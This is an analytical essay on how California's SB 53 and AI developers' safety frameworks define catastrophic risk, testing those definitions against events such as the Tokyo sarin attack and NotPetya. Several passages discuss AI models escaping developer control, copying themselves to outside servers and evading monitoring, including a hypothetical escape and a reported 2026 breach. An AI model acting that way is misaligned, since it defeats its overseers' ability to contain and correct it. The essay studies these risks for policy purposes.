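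OpenAI's sentence also leaves out the statute's three kinds of conduct and its exclusions. Instead, OpenAI lists the European Code's four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the Code, describes the first two in almost the same words. For loss of control, OpenAI adds California's list of crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft.

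OpenAI's cyber category is broader than SB 53 because it covers models that lower the barriers for malicious actors. It therefore includes attacks that a human hacker supervises step by step, which the statute leaves out.

OpenAI's procedures cover less than its definition does. Like the statute's definition, OpenAI's includes risks from developing and storing a model, but its risk assessments apply to models it has released. Models used internally are assessed only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A separate security chapter covers the theft of unreleased models.

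### Harmful manipulation returns

OpenAI included harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category it had dropped from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new category covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. OpenAI almost certainly added it because the European Code requires an assessment of this risk, a requirement SB 53 does not have.

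OpenAI says it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation, while it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories. It sets three risk tiers for each of those categories but describes none for manipulation. It also argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand, which is close to what it said when it removed persuasion. European law has so far changed which dangers OpenAI lists, but there is less evidence that it has changed how the company tests its models.

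### What OpenAI relied on before May

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, almost five months before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. The best evidence of which document served as OpenAI's framework under the law in the meantime comes from a February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated it as the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework because it could not rule out that the model was that capable.

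The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework required at that level. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

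In the statements that Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not object that the watchdog had picked the wrong document. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that the framework was then both OpenAI's own safety policy and its compliance document under the law. If so, OpenAI relied for five months on a published framework built around harm to thousands of people to comply with a law that covers harm to as few as 51. The state has announced no finding on whether that was adequate, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the February release.

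The Frontier Governance Framework does not repeat the requirement at the centre of that dispute. In the framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but makes no specific commitment about misalignment for models that are highly capable in cybersecurity. Anyone bringing the same complaint today would first have to argue that the Preparedness Framework still applies.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

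Anthropic separated its compliance document from its voluntary policy earlier. It released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new document would address SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

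The phrase "otherwise differs" is more careful than OpenAI's "go beyond" because it doesn't imply that the voluntary policy is stricter in every respect. Since February 2026, Anthropic has included the statutory thresholds only in its compliance documents, so it too uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses. The compliance documents use the legal definition, while the voluntary policy uses the term in its plain sense and gives far more extreme examples.

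Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework lists the kinds of danger the framework covers but gives no figures. The dangers are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. Unlike OpenAI's list, Anthropic's does not include manipulation. Cyber offence has no capability threshold of its own in Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, so the compliance framework covers a danger that the voluntary policy largely leaves out, much as OpenAI's compliance document does with manipulation.

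### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google

xAI kept everything in one document. In its framework of December 30, 2025, xAI stated that the document complied with SB 53, and copied out the statute's main definition with the figures and the three kinds of conduct. It added that the risks it covers are "not limited to" catastrophic risk in that sense. The legal definition is therefore a minimum, and xAI's models are supposed to apply heightened safeguards to a wider class of requests, including any that pose a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence.

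This is the clearest use of the legal definition by any of these companies, but it changed little about when xAI would release a model, which still depended on the two test scores from its earlier policy. The version effective June 30, 2026 doesn't name the California law and refers only to "applicable laws and regulations". If that version replaced the December one, then within six months xAI went from quoting the statute exactly to not mentioning it, though its duties under the statute stayed the same.

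Meta also has a single framework. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the April version as a more rigorous update of the original policy. Parts of the framework closely track SB 53. Meta plans to give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It also plans to let employees report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk, which is the statute's test for whistleblowers.

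Meta keeps its own definition of catastrophic outcomes. Its three areas of concern are cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, so the list omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 names. Meta also acknowledges that some catastrophic harms fail its criteria for inclusion, for instance because they unfold gradually, and leaves those to other safety processes. Meta is free to do this in a voluntary policy, but SB 53 has no such criteria, so if this is Meta's only framework under the law, the company would need to cover the missing risks somewhere. An employee who wanted to report a danger to 60 people would also have to know that the legal threshold for catastrophic risk is lower than Meta's description suggests.

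Microsoft also has a single framework, which describes severity in its own terms. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a separate compliance framework. Its Frontier Safety Framework gives no figures for "severe harm," so if that document also serves as Google's framework under SB 53, readers have to look up the legal figures themselves.

| Company | Arrangement | Severity definition in the document closest to the law |
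|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two documents | Refers to the statute; its own summary has "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" |
| Anthropic | Two documents | Statutory thresholds, which the voluntary policy leaves to compliance documents |
| xAI | One document | Statute quoted in December 2025; no figures in June 2026 |
| Meta | One document | Own wording, no general figure |
| Microsoft | One document | Own wording, no general figure |
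| Google DeepMind | Apparently one document | "Severe harm", no figure |

### The case for two documents

A severity definition that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. OpenAI uses its threshold of thousands of victims to concentrate on a few dangers, and California's lower figures would defeat that purpose if OpenAI used them instead. But a compliance framework has to cover an attack with 60 victims because the law does, even if the company thinks its best researchers should be working on pandemics.

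A separate compliance document also lets a company that operates in California, New York, Illinois and Europe adapt to an amended definition in one of them without changing its account of the worst dangers. This advantage is small for now because the three states use nearly the same wording.

The most persuasive argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance document is that researchers can be more candid in it. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so any ambitious commitment in that framework could lead to a violation. OpenAI wrote the passage at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in April 2025, months before the law existed, and by the following February a watchdog was citing it as grounds for a fine. A lawyer who saw that would advise the company to promise less. In a separate voluntary policy, researchers can still write down what they think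 a careful company should do, including things they aren't sure the company can manage.

A single framework could contain both a legal minimum and a separate, stricter set of rules for the worst outcomes. xAI's December text partly did this, and METR designed its template to meet both the European Code and SB 53. But combining them would make the stricter rules enforceable, which a cautious company wants to avoid.

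### The case against

Critics can reply to the argument about candour that a company that moves its most demanding promises out of the document the law clearly covers can weaken them later with little legal risk. OpenAI's promise to halt development, for example, is in its Preparedness Framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but about development it says only that a model "may be approved" to continue if the risk is acceptable.

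Companies often revise their voluntary promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2025 and five since February 2026. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as models improved or competition grew. Anthropic's pledge to pause, however, was in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison by an advocacy group that works on extreme risks, criticises Anthropic for retreating from that pledge in version 3.0, two months after the announcement. Anthropic published the new version openly, but SB 53 did not prevent the change.

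The index doesn't show that having two documents causes such retreats. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, but Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have only one framework each, and OpenAI made its main revision a year before it had a second framework. Competition is a likelier cause, since some of the companies made their new conditions depend on what their rivals do.

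OpenAI can also rewrite the Frontier Governance Framework, which limits how firmly the document binds the company. Its legal staff oversee changes, board committees review the important ones, and the company promises to publish those, with its reasons, within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it, "changing it as needed". A company that dropped a promise from its compliance framework would have to explain itself publicly, which is a real deterrent but much weaker than a ban.

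The division between documents limits the effect of the lower severity threshold, even if no company ever weakens a promise. The lower threshold is in the compliance document, while the more demanding commitments are in the voluntary one, which applies them to much larger disasters. OpenAI's risk tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks closely follow the capability thresholds it had already set for harm to thousands, so adopting California's figures did not give it a lower trigger for action. OpenAI's compliance document now clearly covers a danger that might kill 300 people, but the promise to stop development is still in the voluntary document.

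## The definitions applied to the same events

OpenAI's figures for severe harm are at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, on the lowest reading. That is about 40 times the legal figure for people and 200 times the legal figure for money. Dividing the money by the number of people gives $20 million per person under the law and $100 million under OpenAI's definition.

### What the ratios mean

US government agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death when they weigh a regulation's costs against its benefits. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department derives this figure from what people are willing to pay to reduce their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying,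 together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

At $14.2 million each, 50 deaths come to $710 million. The law's $1 billion is fairly close to that, at about 1.4 times as much. Two thousand deaths come to $28.4 billion, and OpenAI's $200 billion is about seven times as much.

The near match in the law is probably a coincidence. California's legislators did not explain either figure, and both definitions count serious injuries as well as deaths. This kind of analysis usually values an injury at less than a death, so the match disappears if most of the 51 victims survive. The match will also change over time, because the ratio in the law is fixed while the Department of Transportation raises its value to keep up with prices and real incomes. That value has risen by about 3.5% a year from $9.1 million for 2012, and at that pace it would reach $20 million around 2035.

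OpenAI's ratio is much less certain. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 to 9,000 people and "hundreds of billions" could mean $200 billion to $900 billion, so the ratio might be anywhere from about $22 million to $450 million per person. Even the lowest figure is above the government's value.

The ratios of $100 million per death for OpenAI and $20 million for California would show how each values a life only if the drafters had meant the death and dollar figures to describe equally bad outcomes. There is no sign that they did. A high dollar figure is useful because storms, bankruptcies and bad investments regularly destroy billions of dollars without prompting calls for new safety policies, while single events that kill 50 people are rarer. The government's value measures what people will pay to avoid small risks, so it isn't a price for the lives of 50 particular people either.

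Each definition joins its two thresholds with "or" and has no rule for combining them. Suppose a model's help led to a nerve-agent attack that killed 40 people, seriously injured nobody else and destroyed $900 million of property. The attack would meet neither of California's thresholds, although the total harm would be nearly $1.5 billion, counting each death at the government's value. An attack that killed 51 people and damaged no property would qualify, although the same method would put its total harm at about $724 million.

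### Six events and four definitions

The table applies SB 53, OpenAI's 2025 definition and Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 definitions to four real events and two invented ones. It assumes that a frontier model foreseeably and materially contributed to each event. This assumption satisfies the causal link in SB 53, but the law also requires the model to have engaged in one of three kinds of conduct, so some answers depend on what the model did.

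The supposition is also not enough to meet Anthropic's 2023 definition, which requires that the harm would have been impossible without the model. People caused all four of the real events without a model, so for those events the table needs the further assumption that the model was indispensable this time.

| Event | Toll | SB 53 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
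| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 12 or 13 deaths, 54 severe injuries | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | No, too few people | No, too few deaths | Probably not |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | About $10 billion | Only if the model acted without human oversight | No, too little money | No, too little money | Probably not |
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 2,977 deaths | No, if people directed the attack | Yes | Yes, if the model was indispensable | Unclear |
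| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | At least 7 million deaths | Yes, if it began with a weapon | Yes | Yes, if the model was indispensable | Yes |
| Fraud against 6,000 companies | $3 billion | No, separate incidents | No, too little money | No, too little money | Probably not |
| Escape that harms no one | None | Depends on the harm that was foreseeable | No | No | Only if it risked a far greater harm |

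### Tokyo: who counts as injured

On March 20, 1995, five members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo carried bags of sarin, a liquid nerve agent, onto Tokyo subway trains and punctured the bags with sharpened umbrellas. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, gives a toll of 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured and 980 moderately affected. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives police figures of 13 deaths and 6,226 injury reports. It calls the attack the largest terrorist attack on civilians with a warfare nerve agent in modern times.

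The attack's 12 deaths are far below California's threshold of 51 victims, but SB 53 also counts serious injuries. Including the 54 severe injuries brings the total to 66, and the attack meets the threshold if at least 39 of those injuries are "serious" in the legal sense. The law doesn't define "incident", however, and the sarin leaked on several trains. If a court treated each train as a separate incident, the number of victims on each might fall below 51, though that would be a strange reading of one coordinated attack.

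The model's help would also have to go beyond public information, which the statute reproduced in AGORA excludes. Repeating a published description of sarin would fall under this exclusion, but working out why a particular batch had failed probably would not.

Sixty-six victims are about 3% of OpenAI's minimum. Including everyone who was moderately affected raises the total to 1,046, which is only about half the minimum. The attack reaches the thousands only if most of the people who filed an injury report suffered a "grave injury", which cannot be true of all of them.

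If OpenAI adds separate attacks together, as parts of its framework suggest, 31 attacks like this one would count as severe harm. A model that made such attacks common could then cause severe harm even if no single attack was severe. California's definition would cover the first of these attacks, but it doesn't add attacks together. Aum Shinrikyo had also released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people and injuring about 660. Under SB 53, that attack would have to qualify on its own, which, with eight deaths, would require at least 43 serious injuries.

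So the largest terrorist attack with a nerve agent falls well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI could fairly answer that its framework is for dangers with no precedent, and that it tracks chemical weapons anyway.

### NotPetya: whether a human was in charge

In June 2017, Russian military hackers spread a destructive program called NotPetya through updates to Ukrainian accounting software. It wiped computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the magazine Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment had put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

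This total is ten times California's threshold, but not all of it was damage to property. The wiped data and software probably count as intangible property, but delayed cargo and lost sales are harder to count as property. Any fall in the victims' share prices is excluded. Still, only a little more than a tenth of the total has to qualify, so the losses probably meet the monetary threshold.

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose the hackers had asked a model to write NotPetya, checked its code and released the program themselves. The model would have contributed materially to $10 billion in losses, but the attack would still fall outside the definition, because the law counts expert-level assistance only for the weapons it lists.

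NotPetya would not meet this test even if a model had written it and it had spread without human supervision. The frontier model itself must be "engaging in conduct", and a program that a model wrote is not a frontier model. The attack would meet the test if the hackers had given the model a broad goal and left it to choose the targets, write the program and release it. One attack could therefore meet the test while another with the same victims and losses did not. That makes sense if the legislature was mainly worried about machines acting alone, but it makes the test a poor guide to how severe an attack is.

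If a US agency had lawfully released a similar program against a foreign military and it had spread to civilian companies, the risk would not count as catastrophic under SB 53, however much damage the program did, because the law excludes lawful federal activity.

OpenAI's definition has no rule about supervision and counts economic damage of any kind. NotPetya falls short of it because $10 billion in damage is a twentieth of $200 billion. It also falls short of the figures Anthropic gave in 2023, though those were only examples. Under Anthropic's 2026 wording, it's hard to call the disruption "fundamental" because trade went on. Still, someone could argue that an attack on a major shipping line threatened a global system.

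### September 11: nearly 3,000 deaths outside the legal definition

The 9/11 Memorial in New York commemorates 2,977 people killed in the attacks of September 11, 2001: 2,753 at the World Trade Center, 184 at the Pentagon and 40 on the plane that crashed in Pennsylvania. That death toll meets OpenAI's definition if "thousands" begins at 2,000, and the many injured survivors strengthen the case. The economic damage alone might not have met the definition. In 2002 New York City's comptroller estimated the cost to the city at $83 billion to $95 billion, less than half of OpenAI's minimum, though the cost to the whole country was higher.

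SB 53 would probably not cover the deadliest terrorist attack in history, even though the death toll is nearly 60 times California's threshold. The hijackers used airliners, which are not on the law's list of weapons, and people planned and directed everything. If a model had chosen the flights and taught the hijackers to fly, it could have contributed materially to all the deaths without doing any of the three things the law lists. The attack would qualify if a model had taken over the planes by itself or had escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition does cover a nerve-agent attack with 51 victims.

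Incidents in an attack like this can also be hard to count. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers spent years in court over whether the two planes that hit the towers were one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on the wording of the policies. SB 53 has no wording that would settle the question. The count would matter little for the towers or the Pentagon, where each crash killed more than 50 people, but the 40 deaths in Pennsylvania would not be enough if that crash were treated as a separate incident.

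The number of deaths falls within Anthropic's 2023 definition, but the definition's causal test would probably exclude a model that only made the plot easier. The 2026 definition is the hardest to apply. The attack did not threaten humanity's existence, but it led to long wars and changes in security and surveillance in many countries, which might amount to a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In 2023 Anthropic expressly excluded indirect effects that work through society. The 2026 footnote doesn't mention them, so careful readers could disagree about whether the response to an attack counts as part of its harm.

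### A pandemic: whether anyone made a weapon

Governments have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization. The organisation estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, including unreported and indirect deaths. If a group made and released a pathogen this deadly with a model's expert help, it would be a catastrophe under all four definitions, although the 2023 definition would apply only if the group could not have done it without that help.

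Although a pandemic would kill people in nearly every country over several years, all of the deaths would arise from one release of a pathogen. The single-incident rule in California's SB 53 is therefore unlikely to exclude them, but the law's use of the word "weapon" could. Suppose a model helped scientists with a legitimate experiment, and the pathogen they made escaped from the laboratory by accident. SB 53 would not cover this risk, even if the pandemic killed as many people as COVID-19, because nobody made or released a weapon, and the model committed no crime and didn't evade anyone's control.

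OpenAI's definition has no such gap, because it depends only on the size of the harm. Anthropic's 2026 definition would also very likely cover an accident on this scale, although the company's chemical and biological thresholds concern weapons. OpenAI's highest biological threshold is somewhat broader. It includes a model that can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a dangerous biological agent without human intervention. OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create novel threats of the worst kind could cause millions of deaths.

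### A fraud in thousands of parts

Suppose a model, working without supervision, persuades 6,000 companies to pay false invoices averaging $500,000 each, for a total loss of $3 billion. The crimes in SB 53 include "theft by false pretense", so its definition presumably treats stolen money as property. An earlier draft removed any doubt by referring to "rights in money or property", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

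The fraud is excluded because each theft is $500,000, far below $1 billion. The state could argue that one model running one campaign is a single incident. But the legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill, so a court might well conclude that it did not intend to count a campaign as a single incident.

OpenAI's framework more easily allows the thefts to be added together, but their $3 billion total is only 1.5% of $200 billion, still far too small to meet its definition of severe harm.

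If the fraud were a hundred times larger, with 600,000 companies losing $300 billion, it would meet OpenAI's definition. It would also match the figure in Anthropic's 2023 definition, although Anthropic wrote of "events" of that size and didn't explain whether many thefts could count as one event. Losses on that scale might damage confidence in ordinary payments enough to meet the 2026 definition. Each theft would still be $500,000, so California's definition would exclude them all unless a court accepted the argument about a single campaign.

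### An escape that harms no one

In the last case, a model copies itself to a server outside its developer's control and runs there for a week before engineers find it and shut it down. It injures nobody and steals nothing. The closest real event is the 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems.

No harm has occurred, so there is no severe harm under OpenAI's definition. SB 53 and Anthropic's policies define a risk, however, and a harmless escape can reveal a serious one. Evading a developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53, but there must also have been a foreseeable and material risk that such an escape would contribute to harm above the legal thresholds. That depends on what the model was able to do. There probably was no such risk if it could barely keep itself running, but there might have been if it could break into hospitals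 or power stations.

Because nobody was hurt, the duty to report the escape depends mainly on whether the model deceived its developer. A model that simply left through an unsecured network connection might not have deceived anyone.

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered escapes separately from its definition of severity, and treated them as something to prevent even if they led to no devastation. It listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" as an example of a containment risk, a danger that comes from merely possessing a powerful model. Anthropic also promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outstripped the company's containment measures.

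Under the 2026 definition, the escape counts only if it creates a risk of one of the most severe potential harms. A copy that engineers have deleted probably doesn't create such a risk. The case for counting the escape would be much stronger if another copy had survived and nobody could find it, because Anthropic is concerned about models committing sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

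### What the law covers and the voluntary definitions leave out

California's definition covers a wide range of events between its own figures and OpenAI's, provided that they involve one of the three kinds of conduct. Examples are a nerve-agent attack the size of Tokyo's and a cyberattack the size of NotPetya that a model carries out alone. The upper limit of this range is much harder to place if Anthropic's 2026 definition is used instead of OpenAI's. It could be a few thousand deaths or closer to the toll of COVID-19.

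The band matters because it contains some of the worst past events, including the largest terrorist attack with a nerve agent. Losses from NotPetya, which many people consider the costliest cyberattack so far, are in the same range. A company that used only OpenAI's figures could conclude that a repeat of either would not be severe. Under California's definition, a repeat of the nerve-agent attack would count as severe if a model gave expert help, and this is the best argument for a lower number in the law.

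The argument is weaker for dangers that OpenAI already tracks, because safeguards against a large attack usually work against a small one too. The lower figure matters most where the harm has a natural limit. A radiological device, for example, is very unlikely to injure many thousands of people.

### What the voluntary definitions cover and the law leaves out

OpenAI's definition covers economic losses that are not property damage. If a model shut down a large country's payment system for several weeks, businesses might lose $250 billion in output while their buildings, equipment and data remained intact. This would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but the property damage might not reach $1 billion.

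The difference is clearest for a stock market crash. If a model caused share prices to fall by $2 trillion, none of that loss would count under California's law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature added this exemption and several others in response to the bill's opponents. The exemption is defensible, since share prices can recover within days of a sharp fall, and the fall itself doesn't destroy physical assets such as factories. OpenAI doesn't exclude such losses, but it doesn't specify whether a fall in share prices is "economic damage".

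The definitions also differ on accidents. The committee warned that widespread use of a few models could make health care and finance vulnerable to a flaw in one of them. Suppose that hospitals in many countries used the same model to calculate doses, and an error killed 5,000 patients before anyone noticed. OpenAI's definition would cover the deaths if the company added them together. California's would not, because the model did not help with a weapon, evade control or launch a cyberattack, and a mistaken calculation isn't murder or assault.

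The committee also discussed harms that neither California's figures nor OpenAI's can measure. It quoted Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who feared that persuasive AI could erode people's ability to cooperate and take part in civic life. It also noted that those who control powerful systems might use them to suppress dissent. Yet the bill it was analysing covered these dangers only if they also led to mass casualties or the loss of property.

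Anthropic's 2026 definition is the only one of the four that could plausibly cover political destabilisation without deaths, such as a bloodless seizure of power. A single stolen election in a nuclear power might also qualify under it, but one in a small country probably would not.

Job losses are harder to classify under OpenAI's definition than under the others. The phrase "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" could, if read literally, include wages that workers lose when companies replace them with AI. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, and unemployment that built up gradually might not meet its requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Anthropic ruled out such indirect effects in 2023. Under California's law, a lost job isn't damage to property, and ordinary automation isn't on the list of covered conduct.

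It is harder to find an event that only Anthropic's 2023 definition covers, because its figures were close to OpenAI's and its causal test was stricter. But it introduced its figures with "for example", so an event could fall short of them and still count. Suppose hackers used a model, supervising it throughout, to shut down hospitals and power stations, killing 1,500 people, injuring few others and doing $150 billion of damage. California's definition excludes attacks that humans supervise, and neither the deaths nor the damage would reach OpenAI's minimums. Anthropic could still have counted the combined result as "large-scale devastation" if the hackers could not have caused it without the model.

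Some serious events fall outside all four definitions. For example, a terrorist group might use a model to plan a conventional bombing that killed 300 people. That death toll is below OpenAI's threshold and Anthropic's 2023 figures, the bombing would almost certainly not count as one of the "most severe potential harms" in the 2026 policy, and California's definition does not cover conventional bombs. An attack in which hackers supervised a model while it did $50 billion of damage, five times as much as NotPetya, would probably fall outside all four as well.

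## From a severity definition to a test of a model

Developers can test whether a model answers questions about virology, finds flaws in software or plans a laboratory procedure, but they cannot test whether it would help kill 51 people or 2,000. To use a severity definition, a developer therefore has to turn the size of a disaster into a description of what a model can do, and then turn that description into a score on a test. The score mostly does not reflect the number of victims in the definition.

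### Biological weapons, step by step

OpenAI sets out the process in its Preparedness Framework and uses biological weapons as its example of testing.

1. OpenAI starts from its definition of severe harm, with its threshold of thousands of victims.
2. Its staff describe a scenario that could do this much harm, such as a terrorist with some scientific training making and releasing a known pathogen. The company's Safety Advisory Group has to approve these scenarios.
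3. They work out what the attacker lacks and a model could supply. For a novice, this is mainly expert knowledge and help with laboratory work.
4. They write a threshold. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.
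5. They test the model on five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tests cover sensitive information, such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong, and whether the model can use tools to order materials online. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have reached the threshold.
6. If the model has reached it, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users and limit who gets access.

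Each step from a severity definition to a test of a model requires a choice that the previous step doesn't determine. A novice with a known pathogen could cause thousands of deaths, and so could a state laboratory with a new one, but a threshold written for the novice may not suit the laboratory. "Meaningful" assistance could mean doubling a novice's chance of success or multiplying it by ten.

The fourth step omits the number of victims. OpenAI's High threshold refers to known threats without specifying how many people they could kill, and the associated risk is more frequent attacks, not a number of deaths.

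The fifth step is probably the least reliable. A model might answer every question about growing a bacterium and still be little use to someone who can't keep a sample sterile. OpenAI tries not to underestimate its models, for example by testing versions that rarely refuse requests. But it acknowledges in the Frontier Governance Framework that some tests that can help rule out a capability can't prove that a model has it.

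OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The announcement describes what Astra might be able to do to well-defended systems but does not estimate the damage.

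Outsiders can't fully check the fifth step from the framework alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests, so readers have to look for them in system cards, the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models.

### Thresholds under SB 53

SB 53 settles only the first of these steps. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses its thresholds for identifying models capable of posing a catastrophic risk. The law allows several tiers of thresholds but doesn't specify where any of them should be.

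Two developers using the same legal figure of more than 50 people could therefore set different thresholds. One might set its threshold at a model that helps a biology graduate make a known pathogen, and the other at a model that could guide someone with no training.

Leaving this to developers makes sense because tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly, and a legislature that wrote one into law would soon have to replace it. But the legal figure then affects a company's decisions only if the company derives its thresholds from that figure. OpenAI's two documents make it possible to check whether it did this, because the company wrote one set of thresholds for harm to thousands of people and, 13 months later, another for a law whose definition of severe harm starts at 51 people.

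### OpenAI's two sets of thresholds

The Preparedness Framework has two levels for each Tracked Category, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could introduce unprecedented pathways. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what public sources already provide, and Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to High and Critical.

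| Danger | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, lower level | High: enables novices to create known threats | Tier 2: the same | Quotation marks around "novice" are gone |
| Biological and chemical, upper level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Tier 3: the same | None |
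| Cyber, lower level | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Tier 2: the same, as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | Small organisations added |
| Cyber, upper level | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Tier 3: the same | A hyphen and an article |
| Self-improvement or loss of control, lower level | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Tier 2: works about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Different test |
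| Self-improvement or loss of control, upper level | Critical: fully automated AI research | Tier 3: outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring | Different test |

The two documents have almost identical wording on biological, chemical and cyber dangers. In both, OpenAI also gives the same general explanation of its levels, as things a model might help someone do, or do on its own, that could "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm".

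The only substantive change in these four pairs is the reference to small organisations. Read strictly, it makes the compliance document's cyber threshold harder to reach, because a model that helped only large criminal groups or government hackers could be High without being in Tier 2. OpenAI may have meant only to illustrate who would benefit. Either way, the change doesn't lower the threshold to match the smaller legal figures.

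The wording differs in the last two pairs because the frameworks address different dangers. The Preparedness Framework measures how much a model speeds up AI research, while the Frontier Governance Framework measures how capable, independent and deceptive it is. The new wording does not reflect a change from thousands of victims to 51. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

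The compliance document adds examples that fit SB 53 better than the thresholds do. In the Tier 2 example for weapons, a model gives information similar to what a specialist could offer in person and hard for a non-specialist to find on the open internet. This is close to the law's test of expert-level assistance and its exclusion of public information. OpenAI seems to have considered the kinds of conduct in the law, but there is no sign that it recalculated anything to match the law's number of victims.

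### Why the wording matches

One explanation is that a capability that could kill 50 people could usually kill thousands. This is most plausible for contagious diseases. Someone who can make and release a pathogen that spreads easily doesn't need much more skill to infect 5,000 people than to infect 50, because infected people pass it on. A developer worried about either outcome would look for the same abilities, so it could reasonably use the same thresholds for both.

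The explanation is much weaker for chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person. The attackers in Tokyo had sarin and trained chemists, and they still killed or severely injured only about 66 people. Harming thousands would have required a purer agent, a larger quantity or a better way to disperse it. A developer using the legal figure should worry about a model that helps with an attack the size of Tokyo's, even if the model couldn't help make a larger one possible.

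OpenAI's tiers don't clearly cover a model that helps trained chemists fix a failed batch of a known nerve agent. Tier 2 is about novices, and Tier 3 is about novel threats or a fully automated biological process. The closest description is in Tier 1, which includes models that lower barriers for experts. Its examples include troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. But this kind of help could contribute to an attack with more than 50 victims.

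OpenAI could answer that a model this useful to chemists would probably help novices too, and so would reach Tier 2 anyway. That may often be true, but a trained chemist might need the answer to one hard question, whereas a novice needs guidance through dozens of routine steps.

Cyberattacks also cast doubt on the first explanation. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, partly by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Tier 1 includes material help with attacks that use known methods. Such help could contribute to losses above $1 billion, while losses of $200 billion would probably require the more advanced abilities in higher tiers. OpenAI's compliance document, unlike SB 53, covers such attacks even when humans supervise them.

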